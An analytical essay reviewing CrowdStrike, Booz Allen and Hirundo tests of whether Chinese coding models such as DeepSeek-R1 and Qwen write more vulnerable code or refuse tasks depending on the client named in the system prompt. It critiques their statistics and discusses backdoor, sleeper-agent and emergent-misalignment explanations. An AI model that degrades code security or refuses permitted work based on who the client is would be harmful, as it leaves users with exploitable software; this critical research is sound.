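Ozerov found that some models described China more favourably when a prompt placed them at a Chinese company rather than an American one. Coding models often receive similar information from system prompts that mention who the software is for. A payment page needs the same protection whether its owner is in Ohio or Lhasa, so the client's identity shouldn't affect how secure the code is.

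Three companies have tested whether the client affects the code that Chinese models write, and all three have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security software. Booz Allen Hamilton sells AI evaluation and other technology services, many of them to the US government. Hirundo sells the removal of unwanted behaviour from models. No independent group appears to have repeated any of their tests.

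### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the first test. The researchers ran the full R1 from its downloaded weights, without DeepSeek's filters. They wrote 50 coding tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography, and kept each task the same while varying the system prompt. Every version of the prompt told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most added a type of client, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

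121 versions × 50 tasks × 5 repetitions = 30,250 prompts

A judge model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 programs that a person also scored, it was right 91 percent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no client. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a similar rate, 16 percent, for one of the Western open models in the same test. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points.

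That comparison changes both the type of system and the place. The Washington Post had reported on the same research two months earlier, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes figures that help separate the effects of the two.

| Client in the prompt | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
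| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If both publications used the same data, almost half of the increase came from the control system, not Tibet. Each version of the prompt had 250 answers, so the difference between 22.8 and 27.2 percent is only 11 programs, which could easily be chance.

Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results, since the company gives a rate for one very specific client and none for Taiwan or Hong Kong. The published list of clients supports him. The total of 121 versions fits a design in which each place or group appeared in 12 versions, 11 with different descriptions of the client and one with no description. If so, CrowdStrike published the rate for one of Tibet's 12 versions.

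CrowdStrike also says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made R1's code significantly less secure. This finding matters more than the 27.2 percent figure because it presumably covers all the versions for each group, or about 3,000 answers. But with that many answers, even a two-point difference would be statistically significant, and CrowdStrike doesn't publish the size of the effect.

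A follow-up test used a longer prompt that combined several of the sensitive terms in a request for a Uyghur community website. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and in 35 percent of them R1 protected the stored passwords badly or not at all. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike does not report how many times it ran either prompt, and the two sites may have differed in ways other than whom they were for.

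R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models nearly always wrote it. Before refusing, R1 often planned the whole program in its reasoning and sometimes drafted parts of it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that R1 added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, and treats this as evidence that poor training data did not cause them. CrowdStrike's report describes R1 changing course after reasoning only for refusals.

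### Five models and the US government

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports the largest effect. In May 2026 the firm tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the eight tasks asked for a new program, such as a payment page or a console for managing user accounts. Three asked for an extra feature in an existing program, and one asked the model to find ten planted flaws. The system prompt had 27 possible endings, from "for a United States federal agency" to "for a local restaurant". Booz Allen ran the tests in English and Chinese but has published only the English findings.

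The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the client was the US government, and how often the model refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China. The refusal rates come from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
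| MiniMax M2.5 | smaller rise | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | smaller rise | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The two smaller rises were 20 and 5 percent. Claude's score fell by 18 percent, so changes of this size may be ordinary variation. Only Qwen's score, which more than doubled, changed by much more. Booz Allen doesn't explain how it calculated this score or give a margin of error for it. If the score counts flaws, it could have risen just because Qwen wrote a longer program for a government agency.

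The number of runs is another problem. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, every model did every task with all 27 endings in both languages:

5 models × 8 tasks × 27 endings × 2 languages = 2,160 combinations

Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, or less than one scored run for every two combinations. The 3,389 runs include other experiments. Booz Allen warns against judging a model on a single run, and it repeated "key tests" up to 15 times. The 130 percent figure may therefore come from one of the better-tested combinations, but the appendix doesn't give the number of runs behind it.

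Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals. But 70 percent of all runs have no score, and the five models refused an average of only 35 percent even on the tasks designed to provoke refusals. Some of the other unscored runs, such as the requests to find flaws, may have produced nothing to score. If a model refuses some tasks more often for one client than for another, the remaining programs also can't be compared fairly.

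Booz Allen also used longer descriptions of the user, which it calls personas. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer, with no mention of security. The American one works for a defence contractor, where all code "undergoes rigorous security review" and must meet named government standards. A difference in the code written for these two could come from the security wording as easily as from the nationality. The Chinese persona has similar security wording, so it would be a better match for the American one, but Booz Allen doesn't publish that comparison.

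It isn't clear which prompts produced the 130 percent rise. The chart's title refers to a persona, but the appendix labels the chart as the one-line federal agency prompt. If Booz Allen used the American persona, its security wording should have made Qwen's code safer, so the rise would be even more surprising. The same wording could fully explain Claude's improvement.

The one-line prompt avoids this problem, but an important comparison is missing. Booz Allen also ran the tests with a central government agency of the People's Republic of China as the client, and hasn't released the result. Without that result, readers can't tell whether Qwen writes worse code for Americans or for governments in general.

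### The same military task against China and Russia

Booz Allen used a better test for the refusals. It paired tasks directed at China with nearly identical ones directed at Russia, such as writing software to detect a Chinese or a Russian hacking group. A model that refuses military or intelligence work in general should refuse both tasks, while a model biased in China's favor should refuse only the one directed at China.

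According to the appendix, Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", and this held for "all five vendors". But Booz Allen tested only four Chinese models, and the fifth vendor is Anthropic. The refusal rates in the table above also contradict the claim, since DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the China tasks.

Including the Russian tasks doesn't solve this. The appendix lists 20 prompts, 11 about China and 9 about Russia, so a model that refused all the China prompts and none of the Russia prompts would have a refusal rate of 55 percent. That matches Qwen's rate but not those of the other three models. Perhaps Booz Allen counted a task as refused if the model refused it at least once in several attempts, though the appendix doesn't mention such a rule.

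The two China tasks without a Russian partner are a reporting app for Chinese whistleblowers and a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad. These are probably among the most sensitive prompts in the set, and the whistleblower app is the example Booz Allen prints with its chart. The refusal rates therefore can't be used to separate caution about China from caution about weapons unless Booz Allen also publishes each model's rate on the Russian tasks. MiniMax, which refused most, cited a rule against military assistance in its reasoning on one air-defence task, then wrote the code anyway.

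Booz Allen recommends that the United States ban Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Its own results are weak support for a ban by country, because Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models tested, which included Claude.

### One phrase changed in a request to Qwen

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a narrower and much better controlled test by the company Hirundo. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly wrote the same web service, which lets users sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase naming the client changed. Qwen wrote 190 apps for each client and 380 for a neutral comparison, in which the client was either unnamed or a football fan club.

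Hirundo ran each app and attacked it with BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar that includes ready-made attacks. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded. This is better evidence than a judge model's opinion of the code, because a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. Hirundo counted every app that ran and let users log in, whereas BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass a full test of their functions. Most of this small model's apps would have failed that test, so a company could not have used many of the exploitable apps as they were.

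Hirundo highlights three gaps. The percentages come from its appendix, as reported in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

| Clients compared | Problem | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | An attack succeeded | 70% | 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral client | Any user could read everyone's secrets | nearly half | about a third |
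| US defence contractor and neutral client, both with an instruction to write secure code | An attack succeeded | 74% | 59% |

Luria reports these as increases of 19, 28 and 27 percent, which makes Qwen's apps for the favoured clients sound safer than they were. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) points out that more than half of the apps for the Chinese contractor also failed. Users need to check this model's code whoever the client is.

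The measure also isn't comparable with Booz Allen's, which showed a much larger result. If 59 percent of apps are exploitable to begin with, that share can rise by at most 69 percent, to 100 percent of apps, so a rise of 130 percent would be impossible on Hirundo's measure.

Hirundo chose this task because it had the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. The gap may therefore be much smaller, or absent, in most of Qwen's code. This choice also tends to exaggerate the measured gap if the final count included the trial's apps.

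Even for this task, the evidence is moderate. With 190 apps per client, a gap between 70 and 59 percent has a p-value of about 0.02. Hirundo tested four kinds of client for two kinds of failure, which allows 12 comparisons before any security instruction is added. One result at this level among 12 would not be very surprising, but three are more convincing, especially as they come from separate sets of apps.

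### Qwen after retraining

Hirundo then retrained Qwen to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It used behavioural unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behaviour and leave the model's other abilities intact. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of censored or biased answers fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. When the retrained model wrote the apps again, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. On ten other coding tasks, it produced working apps about as often as before.

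Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in a model's weights, and writes that neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen could show where it was. But CrowdStrike had already ruled out DeepSeek's service as the source by running R1 from its downloaded weights.

The retraining could show that political training causes the security gap, but only if the gap shrinks by more than chance would produce. It isn't enough for the gap to be significant before retraining and not significant afterwards. Even if the modified model's apps for the two contractors were equally exploitable, the fall from 11 points to zero would have a p-value of about 0.11 with 190 apps per client. A gap that a company highlights because it is large will also tend to shrink when the test is repeated, even if the model hasn't changed.

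Retraining might also have altered Qwen in ways unrelated to politics. Hirundo could check this by retraining another copy for the same amount on a neutral subject, then testing it on the same clients.

Another comparison in the appendix shows a remaining gap: the modified model's apps for the US defence contractor were significantly worse than those for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that code quality now depends on the client's type of organisation rather than its country. If so, Qwen writes worse code for defence contractors for some reason that the retraining didn't remove. "Closed all three gaps" is accurate for the three that Hirundo chose, but a US defence contractor using the modified model may still get weaker code than a football club.

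### Sabotage, political training or the type of client

Some American politicians and companies have treated these results as evidence of hostile intent. Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who said after CrowdStrike's report that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American national security. Luria refers to "early evidence of backdoors" and compares Qwen to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears.

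The companies themselves are more cautious. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Booz Allen saw no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Hirundo says in an appendix that its study can't determine intent.

Deliberate sabotage also fits the data poorly. R1's highest published rate was for the Islamic State, an unlikely target for Chinese sabotage of American software. Qwen's apps had many security holes regardless of the client, and Kimi's code was no worse for the US government. The results make it very unlikely that the models had a trigger that reliably ruined code for Beijing's opponents in these tests. They can't rule out that a developer deliberately trained in a slight bias, because that would produce the same small differences in averages as an accident.

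CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that political training has a side effect. A model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad may respond badly in general when the name appears, including when it writes code. CrowdStrike links this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. The best-known example is the reverse case, in which models trained to write insecure code became harmful in conversation.

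This explanation fits the groups that CrowdStrike names, and Hirundo's retraining gives it some support. However, CrowdStrike found the same effects, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that such distilled models hardly censor political answers. If political training caused the weak code, the effect would probably have weakened along with the censorship. Weaker models may instead be more easily distracted by irrelevant words in the prompt.

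Models may also react to the type of client. They might associate the Islamic State with crime, or produce a more elaborate and fragile program for a defence contractor than for a football club. Most of the comparisons can't exclude this:

- Booz Allen compared a government agency with no client.
- Hirundo compared a democracy group in Hong Kong with a neutral client, but not with a democracy group somewhere else.
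- CrowdStrike's Uyghur website and football site belonged to different kinds of organisation.

Hirundo's two defence contractors are the exception. They differ only in country, so the type of organisation can't explain the gap between 70 and 59 percent. If that gap isn't chance, Qwen responded to nationality. But this is one gap in one small model on one task, and it doesn't show whether the cause was political training or Qwen's ordinary training text. Chinese text about American defence contractors is probably hostile, and a model could learn that hostility without any instruction from a developer.

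Researchers could get better evidence by varying the client's country and type separately, as in the hiring experiment proposed earlier. They could name a government agency, a defence contractor, a bank and a protest group in each of several countries, and give the same requests to Chinese and American models. The protest groups should include some that Beijing has no quarrel with, such as Catalan separatists. Researchers could use BaxBench's attacks instead of judge models, and should choose the tasks and comparisons before seeing any results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 10 points, they would need about 350 apps per client for each model, nearly twice as many as Hirundo used.

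Even before the cause is settled, developers can leave the client's name out of the system prompt if it makes no difference to what the program should do. This is only a partial solution, because a coding agent can also find the name in the files it edits. None of the three companies tested whether a name there has the same effect.
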